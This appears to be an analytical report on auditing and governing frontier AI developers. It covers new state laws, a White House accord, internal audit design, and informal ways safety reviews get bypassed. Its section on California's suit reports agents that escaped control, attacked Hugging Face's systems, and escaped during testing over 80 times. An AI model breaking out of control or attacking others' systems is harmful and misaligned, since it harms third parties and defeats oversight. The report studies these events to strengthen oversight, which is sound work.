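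The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher rank for auditors. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency may designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization" if it has the expertise and does not depend on the developer for its operations or management. The developer may pay it at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The organisation reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes in its governance and funding. It can lose its designation for conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports.

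Developers have one legal incentive to use California's audit system. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law-firm guide on Mondaq, calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. Developers also have a reason to look for a lenient auditor, because a harsh report could help the plaintiff.

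On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that speeds up both laws. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. It must also open the registry in 2027, though the Mondaq guide gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The order also calls for experts to recommend, by 16 November 2026, whether verification organisations could work on site at developers and check their frameworks and risk assessments.

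### The White House accord

The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, a single page that President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, contains four commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its wording. Each company will:

- monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
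- empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work;
- designate an independent board committee to receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

Having auditors report directly to the board would be a real change at most of these companies. The internal team could become a true internal audit unit, but only if others fix the problems it finds.

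Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The findings go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments includes publishing them.

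*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could also choose its auditor before writing the standards, and if the auditor then helped write them, it would be checking its own work.

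The White House's December wording is also looser than the accord's. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the statement, under which the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An outsider who monitors Heron every day is operating a control, so someone else would have to audit that control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI has already cited its November agreements with four evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord.

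No agency can enforce the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord has no legal force and that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI, creates no duties unless Congress passes it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

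A public promise can still have legal consequences if it misleads people. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. It also states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

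Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls. Logs and messages could settle much of this second allegation. The claim about culture is harder to prove, and the best evidence would probably be records of what managers knew and decided, which a release gate should produce.

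OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. If other developers have the same problem, that is a good argument for rules covering all of them, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI's own statements were deceptive.

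No court has ruled on the case. News reports describe two claims, one of public nuisance and one under California's Unfair Competition Law, both based on general law not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful as well as deceptive business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state also wants court orders to change how the company works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could hurt OpenAI more.

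If the deception claim succeeds, similar reasoning might apply to a company that signs the accord, advertises an independent auditor and then hires one it controls. But the suit draws on incidents that OpenAI reported itself, so other developers may decide it is safer to write less down. Mandatory incident reporting reduces this risk only for incidents serious enough for the law to cover.

### Which parts of independence these rules secure

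In the table, "developer" means that the company under review keeps the power, or that the instrument does not address it.

| Instrument | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls access | Who may publish | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer, from qualified independent evaluators | Developer | Developer, but tests must address systemic risks | Developer, which promises adequate access | Reports go to the AI Office if confidentiality allows | Developer |
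| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| AB 1405 | Developer, from registered auditors without conflicting ties | Developer | Developer; auditor records the scope | Developer; auditor records gaps | Developer | Developer |
| SB 813 | Developer, from designated organisations | Developer, but never according to the result | Developer | Developer | Developer; the organisation reports its methods and funding to the state | Developer |
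| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer, but must include whether controls work | Developer | Developer; findings go to a board committee | Developer |

The American instruments also set no minimum time for a review, and a short deadline can limit a review as much as denying access. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological dangers, had agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release but got only four. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

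None of these rules stops a developer from dropping a reviewer after a bad report. AB 1405 does require auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, so an investigator with a subpoena could later find out what a dismissed auditor had seen.

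## Setting up an internal audit function

Six companies promised internal teams in the White House accord, but those teams need not be independent of the managers they check. A developer that wants an independent team can set it up as an internal audit function that reports to the board.

Two developers have at least the beginnings of an internal audit function. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, an undated job advertisement, describes a new audit team whose work includes AI risks such as model governance and human oversight, but it does not mention OpenAI's safety framework. A companion advertisement, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, covers finance, operations and legal compliance. Anthropic has advertised for someone to lead its internal audit team's work on computer controls for Sarbanes-Oxley, the American law on companies' financial reporting. Either company's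 board could give its auditors safety work, but the advertisements are not evidence that either board has done so.

### The case for internal audit, and the evidence

Schuett argues for internal audit mainly because safety evaluations can fail without the evaluators noticing. A team may never test for a dangerous ability, or a laboratory result may not hold in ordinary use. An internal auditor could examine how the team chose its tests. The auditor could also use early results to predict later ones, and the board could judge from the size of the prediction errors how much weight to give the tests.

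An internal audit function could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. But a rushed release could cost the developer more than a delay. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, although an auditor might not have caught them.

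Schuett proposes adding outside reviewers to guard against senior managers capturing the auditors. The quality of an audit also depends on the auditors' expertise, and few people know both auditing and AI.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with better financial performance, stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk, but gives no effect sizes. These associations are weak evidence, because a well-run company may hire good auditors and also do well for other reasons. Perceived risk could also fall only because an audit reassured people.

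The studies of computer systems are closer to a developer's situation. Schuett reports that Steinbart and colleagues (2012) found that internal audits can improve information security. Stoel and colleagues (2012) found that the quality of such audits depends partly on the auditors' technical competence and on good relations with the people they audit. These results are a reason to hire skilled auditors rather than just set up a unit called internal audit. None of the studies measures whether internal audit prevents rare disasters, which is what matters most for frontier AI. Competent auditors would probably find missing approvals and unpatched computers, but it is much less certain that they would notice that experts had misjudged a model's abilities.

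### The charter and the chief audit executive

The function starts with a charter, a document that sets out its purpose, powers, scope and reporting lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require the chief audit executive to draft it, discuss it with senior managers and get the board's approval. A frontier developer should use the charter to settle questions that would otherwise come up in the middle of a dispute. These include whether auditors may review decisions about internal use as well as public release, and whether they may read raw test results, sit in on release meetings and hire outside experts. The charter should also set how many days managers can delay handing over records before the matter goes to the board.

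Under the standards, the board makes the final decisions about the chief audit executive's job, after hearing managers' views, and about the audit budget. Senior management decides the executive's pay and performance reviews, with only "input" from the board. Managers could therefore still decide the bonus of the person who audits them, so a cautious board would make that decision itself.

The chief audit executive also needs a manager for everyday matters such as expenses, and the standards treat reporting to the chief executive as leading practice. In most companies, that keeps the auditor independent of the departments under audit. It works less well at Anthropic, where the chief executive is one of the two people who approve the Risk Report. OpenAI lists its audit jobs under Finance. If its auditors report to the finance chief on everyday matters, they may be further from release decisions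 than if they reported to the chief executive, but they would be badly placed to audit the accounts.

The Institute of Internal Auditors gives examples of situations that may impair an audit function's independence:

- The chief audit executive has no direct contact with the board.
- Managers try to narrow the scope that the board approved.
- Managers restrict access to records, people or premises.
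- Managers press auditors to drop or change a finding.
- The company cuts the audit budget until the auditors cannot do their job.
- The chief audit executive supervises an audit of an area that he or she also runs.

The chief audit executive has to tell the board about such incidents and confirm the function's independence at least once a year. The board should meet privately with the auditor at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. Heron's developer would need quarterly meetings, since a model can go from first tests to release between two annual ones.

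A board can decline some of these arrangements. A chief audit executive who disagrees should document the board's reasons and make them available to the outside assessors who check the audit function's quality. Anyone judging the function later should ask for this record.

### The rule against auditing one's own work

The standards presume that auditors are not objective about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. This turns the self-review threat described in the accountants' code into a rule with a time limit.

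Suppose an engineer who designed Heron's biology tests joins internal audit in March. Until the following March, someone else has to audit those tests. The engineer may audit the company's computer security straight away, because the rule covers specific activities and not the whole of AI safety. Giving advice can also compromise an auditor's objectivity. If internal audit helped design the release gate, the chief audit executive must confirm that this doesn't compromise a later audit of the gate, and must choose the staff for that audit accordingly.

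The rule is hard to follow at a frontier developer because most of the people who understand the biology tests wrote them. The company may also release three more models during the year the engineer must wait before auditing the tests. By then the engineer's knowledge will be out of date, though less of the engineer's own work will be left to defend.

Schuett recommends both training auditors in AI and training AI governance experts in auditing, because each approach has drawbacks. A developer can also bring in an outside specialist for the part of an audit that no eligible employee understands. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for outside auditors too, both when they come from industry and when they return to it. If nobody suitable is free, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Two-Way Mapping 2017 IPPF Mandatory Elements to 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards* allows alternative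 arrangements in exceptional cases, such as a lack of resources, but the chief audit executive must explain the departure in writing. For Heron, the engineer might explain the biology tests to the auditors but take no part in judging them, though the rule stops working if such exceptions become routine.

Pay can bias auditors as well. The standards warn against judging auditors mainly by feedback from the managers they audit, or by the number of findings they produce. They add that an auditor's investments may create a conflict of interest, or appear to. OpenAI's job advertisements offer equity on top of salary, as is normal in its industry, and equity gives an auditor a personal stake in a successful launch. A board could pay its auditors entirely in cash, but it might then struggle to hire them.

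### Deciding what to audit and how often

Auditors choose their work from a list of everything they could audit, called the audit universe. Gomez and colleagues build it by tracing how each danger could lead to harm and listing every point where the company could stop it. If the danger is an attacker using Heron to break into a power company, these points include the tests of Heron's hacking ability, the filters on its answers, the monitoring of its users, the team that responds to incidents and the decision to release Heron. Auditors will not choose an activity that is missing from the list, so they should compare the list with the organisation chart and with every promise in the safety framework.

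The chief audit executive then ranks the candidates by the risk that remains after existing precautions and proposes a plan for the year to the board. In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allot 100 days to the hacking tests, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response. Those three audits would occupy more than one full-time auditor, so even a well-funded function has to postpone most of its list. The sample plan includes no audit of release decisions, but a small team could sensibly begin with one, because such audits rely mostly on interviews and documents and cause the least disruption.

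An audit of decisions alone can miss a technical failure. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that was hacked in 2017. It had risk registers and written incident procedures but had not fixed known weaknesses in its software. An audit of the surrounding systems would be better at finding such gaps, and can use established methods from computer security. For Heron, it could show whether the company would notice a user getting round the filters, but not how often users succeed. Only tests of the model can measure that, and they need scarce experts and can delay a release. A good compromise is to start with one decision and trace it to the technical evidence behind it.

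High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year, and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits adequate for decision procedures and stable computer systems, but too infrequent for the tests and filters. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but they take engineers away from safety work, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the highest risks or the aftermath of a serious incident. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, or up to half the interval between major releases. Gomez and colleagues also recommend updating the audit plan periodically during the year, which takes much less work than doing more audits because it mainly requires the chief audit executive's time.

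Software can also check some controls continuously, for example by raising an alarm whenever a version of Heron goes live without approval. This burdens engineers least, but somebody has to audit the software. If managers come to rely on the auditors' alarm instead of building their own, internal audit is running part of a control it should be checking. Brundage and colleagues propose a simpler measure, useful however often audits take place, in which each finding states the conditions under which it holds and lapses when they change. A finding about Heron's filters might hold only until engineers next retrain them.

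### Staff and access

An in-house team gets to know the company's systems and can check on fixes over several years. It keeps secrets inside the company, but outsiders may not believe its conclusions. A company can instead outsource the whole function to an audit firm. Outsourcing is quick and brings tested methods, but the firm must see sensitive material and may hope to sell the company consulting. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

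Gomez and colleagues prefer co-sourcing for frontier developers. In this arrangement, an employee serves as chief audit executive, is responsible for the audit plan and brings in specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive files can stay with the company's own auditors. However, the two groups may duplicate work or disagree about who is responsible for a conclusion. The preference is a judgement, since no developer has published a comparison, but co-sourcing addresses the shortage of experts better than either alternative. The chief audit executive should choose the specialists, because the arrangement loses much of its value if the head of research lends or recommends them.

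Internal auditors normally expect access to whatever they need. At a frontier developer, such access would give more people a chance to steal or leak a dangerous model. Gomez and colleagues therefore divide the information into four tiers, which the table applies to Heron.

| Tier | Examples | Suggested access | What auditors cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Ordinary company systems | Who is responsible for a decision |
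| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Ordinary systems, with confidentiality agreements | Whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Supervised access | Whether staff follow the procedure |
| Technical | Model files, logs, raw test results | A sealed computer environment, for a limited time | Whether the technology works as staff report |

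The operational tier matters because staff may not follow procedures that look sound. Gomez and colleagues cite audits that found systematic failures to follow documented procedures in connection with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes. Developers have found ways to share technical material. For example, OpenAI let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited period and at a limited rate.

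Auditors who get too little access can still offer "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the usual "reasonable assurance". They should explain what they did not see and how it affects the result, because a board that notices only the word "assurance" could easily miss the difference.

### A worked example: six months of a release gate

Suppose Heron's developer requires a release committee to approve each version of a model in writing before it goes to employees or the public. The committee must first see finished safety tests of that same version. The board asks internal audit whether this gate worked between 1 January and 30 June. The chief audit executive assigns two auditors who have not helped design the gate or approve releases in the past year.

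The auditors begin with the deployment log, which the company's computers write automatically whenever a version goes live. If they began with the committee's approvals, they would miss any release that had none. The log lists 12 releases, including small updates and versions for employees only, which is few enough to check them all. A company with hundreds of releases would need to check a sample.

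| Record requested | Test |
|---|---|
| Deployment log and approval log | Does every release have an approval? |
| Signed approvals, with the computer's record of the time | Did the committee sign before the release? |
| Digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions | Are they the same version? |
| Raw test reports and the summary for the committee | Had the tests finished, and did the summary include the worst results? |
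| Danger thresholds in the safety framework | Did any release exceed one, and who allowed it? |
| Minutes of the committee and the board | Did a release go ahead despite an unresolved objection? |
| Records of refused, delayed or altered releases | Has the gate ever changed a decision? |
| Interviews with engineers and committee members | Do their accounts match the records? |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. This test and those on thresholds, objections and changed decisions are adapted from suggestions by Gomez and colleagues.

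All 12 releases turn out to have a signed approval, so a careless audit would have stopped there and passed the gate. The times tell a different story, because the committee signed two of the approvals after employees had started using the models. In a third case, the fingerprints don't match. The other nine releases pass every test, and the committee had delayed two of them until engineers repaired a weakness, which is good evidence that the gate can change a decision. The auditors write up the failures in a standard five-part form:

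- Criterion: The release rule requires written approval before release, after finished tests of the same version.
- Condition: Three of the 12 releases broke the rule. The committee approved two internal releases late, by one day and by three days. Engineers retrained a public version after its tests, and nobody tested it again.
- Cause: The deployment software accepts an engineer's word that an approval exists and does not compare fingerprints. The committee meets only once a week, so teams in a hurry release first and collect the signature later.
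- Consequence: Employees used two models for up to three days before anyone had accepted the risk. The company does not know whether the public version meets its safety thresholds.
- Recommendation: The head of testing should test the public version immediately, and the committee should decide whether to withdraw it in the meantime. By 30 September, the head of infrastructure should make the software block any version without a matching approval, and the committee should start deciding urgent cases within one working day.

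The cause is the hardest part to get right. If the auditors had blamed careless engineers, the company would have sent a reminder, and the next team in a hurry would have done the same. The auditors should also tell the board about the untested public version as soon as they find it, weeks before the report is ready.

This audit can show whether the committee saw the right evidence in time, but not whether it judged that evidence well. Its conclusion also depends on the auditors having access to the fingerprints. Without them, the auditors could have confirmed 12 signatures but not that the committee had approved what the company released.

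### How an audit function fails

An audit function can take on so much advisory work that its auditors have helped to design most of what they are supposed to check. OpenAI's advertisements describe its team as both "an independent assurance provider and a trusted advisor". The standards allow this combination, and early advice from an auditor can prevent mistakes. But managers tend to welcome advice more than criticism, so auditors who want to be useful may give more and more of it. Time records would show this as a rising share of days spent on advice. Comparing the names on each audit with those on the design documents for the same system would show whether anyone had audited their own work.

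Managers can also control the scope of audits. They rarely need to forbid one, because they can ask to delay it until after the launch or suggest that another topic is more urgent. Successive drafts of the annual audit plan can reveal this. If the chief audit executive's first draft included the release gate but the version the board approved did not, the company should be able to produce a written reason and name the person who asked for the change. A board that sees only the final version won't know to ask about it. Late or missing replies to requests for records are also evidence, so auditors should log the date of every request and reply.

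Perhaps the most common weakness is that findings are never resolved. Each one needs an owner, a deadline and a description of the evidence that would show the problem is gone. For the release gate, the auditors should try to release a harmless dummy version without an approval and see whether the software stops them, rather than rely on a manager's assurance that it now blocks unapproved versions. Managers may decide to accept a problem instead of fixing it, but a named executive should sign that decision. If the chief audit executive disagrees and the dispute affects the auditors' work, the standards require him or her to give the board the facts.

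The list of findings should show each finding's original deadline, every extension and who granted it. If it shows only the current deadline, a finding that has been postponed four times can look on time. A finding that reappears under a new title in the next audit was probably closed too early. At the usual pace of releases, a problem with the gate that goes unfixed for nine months will affect at least two new models.

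## How reviews are bypassed informally and how to detect it

The auditors of Heron's release gate found late signatures because the company's computers had recorded the signing times. Informal bypasses are harder to detect because the paperwork may still be complete. Reports about AI developers describe six of them: people claim an approval that nobody gave, shorten the time for tests, edit a reviewer's conclusion, relabel a release so that it needs less review, change a rule just before it applies, or settle the outcome in private conversation.

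Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI. Former executives and directors testified under oath in spring 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and reporters have seen many of OpenAI's internal messages. Outsiders know much less about how other developers make decisions, so the number of OpenAI cases is poor evidence that it behaves worse than its competitors.

### Claiming an approval that does not exist

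OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed that it would review models above certain capability levels before their first release or later deployment. The board reviewed GPT-4, among other models.

In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the reporter Keach Hagey. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, based on a New Yorker investigation, adds that Toner found the discrepancy by asking for the documents.

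Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar incident under oath. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). The model was reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023.

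Murati's sworn testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation, but it is still one person's account of a conversation, and she now runs a competing company. However, she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026), which makes a simple grudge less likely. Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati and Toner to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, so the jury did not have to decide what Altman had said about the safety board.

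OpenAI has answered such charges only in general terms. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the directors and in some cases lied to them (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor, who had become OpenAI's chair, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 and found that concerns about product safety did not cause it. His reply largely failed to address Toner's complaint, which was mainly about honesty.

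Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is better established, because Microsoft eventually confirmed it. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Microsoft later denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam. The safety board had not cleared the test. A user in India appears to have complained publicly about the chatbot on 23 November 2022, months before Microsoft launched it, as Fortune (2023) reported. The complaint could not show which model the chatbot used, but it could have prompted someone to ask.

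It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against it and that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders when it went ahead. The New Yorker, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, reports that Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the test. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, heard about it only when an employee asked her after the meeting whether she knew about "the breach". Altman's omission looks worse if he already knew, but these accounts do not establish that he did.

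Microsoft openly broke a rule by running the test without approval. If someone at OpenAI knew and kept quiet in front of the directors, that person also bypassed the review informally. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the reasons the directors dismissed Altman. It also reports testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, on why the precedent mattered. A small test may do little harm, but staff who see it skip review without consequences may conclude that review is optional.

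Claims of approval can also be vague. In 2024, Altman told an internal meeting that OpenAI's safety teams had been "looped in" on a plan to raise trillions of dollars for computer chips. Jan Leike, who helped lead one of those teams, sent a message urging Altman not to imply falsely that the teams had approved it. Being "looped in" can mean only having received an email about a plan, so a release committee should never accept the phrase as evidence of consent.

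The committee should get each approval directly from the person who gave it, never from the person who wants the release. If the product lead says the lawyers have exempted Heron from review, the committee should ask the lawyers for a signed exemption that names the version and the rule. The deployment software should treat "not required" like any other approval and block Heron's release without that signature. A developer that shares its models with a partner also needs the partner's deployment records, because its own log would not show a test that the partner ran, as Microsoft did.

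### Compressing the time for tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic dangers into a single week to meet the launch date, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its Preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests had been finished but the schedule had been too tight. That the company set the date first is therefore fairly well established, but whether the tests suffered is disputed.

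In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation plausibly speeds up tests that run thousands of questions through a model, but it is less likely to speed up work that depends on a person finding a new way to misuse the model. SecureBio had four days with Astra in 2026, which suggests that the pressure on outside testers has continued.

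David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Both statements could be true, because a company can pause when testing turns up an alarming result and still give its testers too little time to find such results.

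Haste can also weaken the precautions around the tests. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, two employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. This account comes from a New York Times story that DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The reporters saw messages describing the employees' concerns, but the only evidence that the company then added no protection is the employees' word. OpenAI said that it took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. Nobody has shown that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in, but the emails are strong evidence that some employees foresaw the danger.

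A shortage of computing power can limit safety work as much as a shortage of time. In 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that the team received 1 to 2 per cent. OpenAI disputes a related claim that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. The team did research and did not approve releases, but a testing team could lose its resources in the same way.

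A review that was given too little time often looks normal in the final report, because the report lists only completed tests. If Heron's testers plan 40 tests, finish 31 and report 31 passes, the committee would see a perfect score unless the report also listed the nine missing tests and who dropped them. Reviewers should therefore file their test plan before anyone sets a launch date. The developer should also set a minimum testing period that starts when reviewers receive the final version, and restart the relevant tests if engineers change it. If a reviewer runs out of time and reports "insufficient evidence", the release committee should treat that as a missing approval.

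### Editing the reviewer's conclusion

In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch of the chatbot Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported the following month that Jen Gennai, who led their group, had changed their risk assessment by removing the recommendation against release and playing down the dangers. Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks.

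Both sides therefore agree that Gennai changed the document but disagree about whether the changes made it less accurate. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing both versions. But even if the reviewers had exceeded their role and got some facts wrong, the people deciding whether to launch Bard would have benefited from knowing that two specialists opposed it. Gennai could have left the assessment unchanged and attached a signed note explaining any errors, and the decision-makers would then have seen the disagreement.

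Most edits to a draft review probably improve it, but an edit is suspicious if it changes the severity of a finding or the recommended response without giving a reason. Version history makes such edits easy to find, provided that managers cannot delete it or move the text into a new document. The simplest protection is for the reviewer to sign and lock the assessment before any manager edits it. The committee then receives the locked version with the manager's comments. If the reviewer later changes a conclusion, for example from "unsafe" to "inconclusive", the record should include the new evidence that led to the change and the name of whoever asked for it.

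### Relabelling the release

Gennai's reply points to another way to bypass a review, which is to call the product an experiment. If that label applied to Bard meant that the reviewers had no say in its release, it could go ahead whatever they had found. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety documentation and explained that the release was "experimental". OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying that it was not a frontier model. Google said it had tested its model, and a model that is weaker than its predecessors may need less scrutiny. These two cases concern what the companies published, and are not evidence that either skipped its internal review.

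Meta gave its product teams more influence over how much review they get. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of risks to privacy and society. A team would fill in a questionnaire about its product, AI would identify the risks, and the team would usually receive an instant decision. Human reviewers would no longer examine each product by default. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. But internal documents seen by NPR showed that the company was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety.

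Meta's plan was an open change of policy, not in itself an informal bypass, and automation could give experts more time for the hardest cases. But the team that wants to launch also supplies the answers that determine how closely the launch is reviewed. An engineer who describes a new feature as "a minor update" may get it approved without telling an outright lie. After a few months, teams would know which answers lead to instant approval.

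Developers can make relabelling harder by defining release categories using facts that others can check. For Heron, these could include its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, the number of people who can use it and the tools it can operate. An "experiment" open to ten million people would then get the same review as any other public release. Somebody outside the product team should choose the category. Human reviewers should also re-examine some of the models released as low-risk, without telling the teams which ones, and publish internally how often the label was wrong.

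### Changing the rule before it binds

Anthropic's safety policy used to group precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained models that needed ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. By then the policy no longer included this promise. It described some of the abilities that would require ASL-4 but left the safeguards for a future update. Obsolete reported at the time that Anthropic had quietly backed away from its commitment.

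Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced that the standard was in force. The safeguards no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Anthropic disclosed the change in its public change log, but critics objected to the timing because a company that lowers a requirement days before it applies can then report having met it.

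There are good reasons to revise a safety policy. Anthropic wrote its first safety policy before it had much experience of applying one, and a company that cannot correct a bad rule will probably write vaguer rules. But the power to revise also lets managers remove any rule that becomes inconvenient. A former OpenAI researcher told The New Yorker that Altman had a habit of building structures that looked constraining on paper and later manoeuvring around them, according to IBTimes UK. This is one critic's judgement of one executive. A board at any developer could check for the same pattern by comparing the dates of policy changes with the dates of test results.

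A waiting period would remove much of the temptation to weaken a requirement that a model is about to fail. If a relaxed rule applied only to models whose tests began after the change, Heron's team could not use it to get Heron through. The board could waive the waiting period in an emergency, after reading a short statement of how Heron would fare under the old and new rules. Anthropic's directors, who vote on every policy change, can judge the timing of a change only if somebody tells them which models are waiting for a decision.

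### Settling the outcome before the meeting

When Altman became OpenAI's chief executive, he had a private understanding with two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, that he would resign if they both asked him to. All three confirmed the pact to The New Yorker, though Brockman described it as informal and Altman disputed that it was a condition of getting the job. The directors were alarmed when they found out, because the power to remove a chief executive belonged to them. The pact was arguably an extra restraint on Altman, but nobody relying on OpenAI's official rules could have known who could remove him in practice.

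Oral decisions also make it hard to establish later what anyone knew. The law firm's inquiry into Altman's dismissal ended in oral briefings, with no written report. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had been briefed, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". A written report with a list of recipients would have prevented the dispute.

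Minutes help only if they are accurate. Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, objected to the terms on which the company created its profit-making arm. According to notes from the time, he voted against them, but the minutes record an abstention. The New Yorker reports that a lawyer had warned that a dissenting vote might give others a reason to investigate. OpenAI says that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining. The vote was about corporate structure, not model safety, but a release committee could lose a dissent in the same way. Each member should therefore confirm that their vote was recorded correctly.

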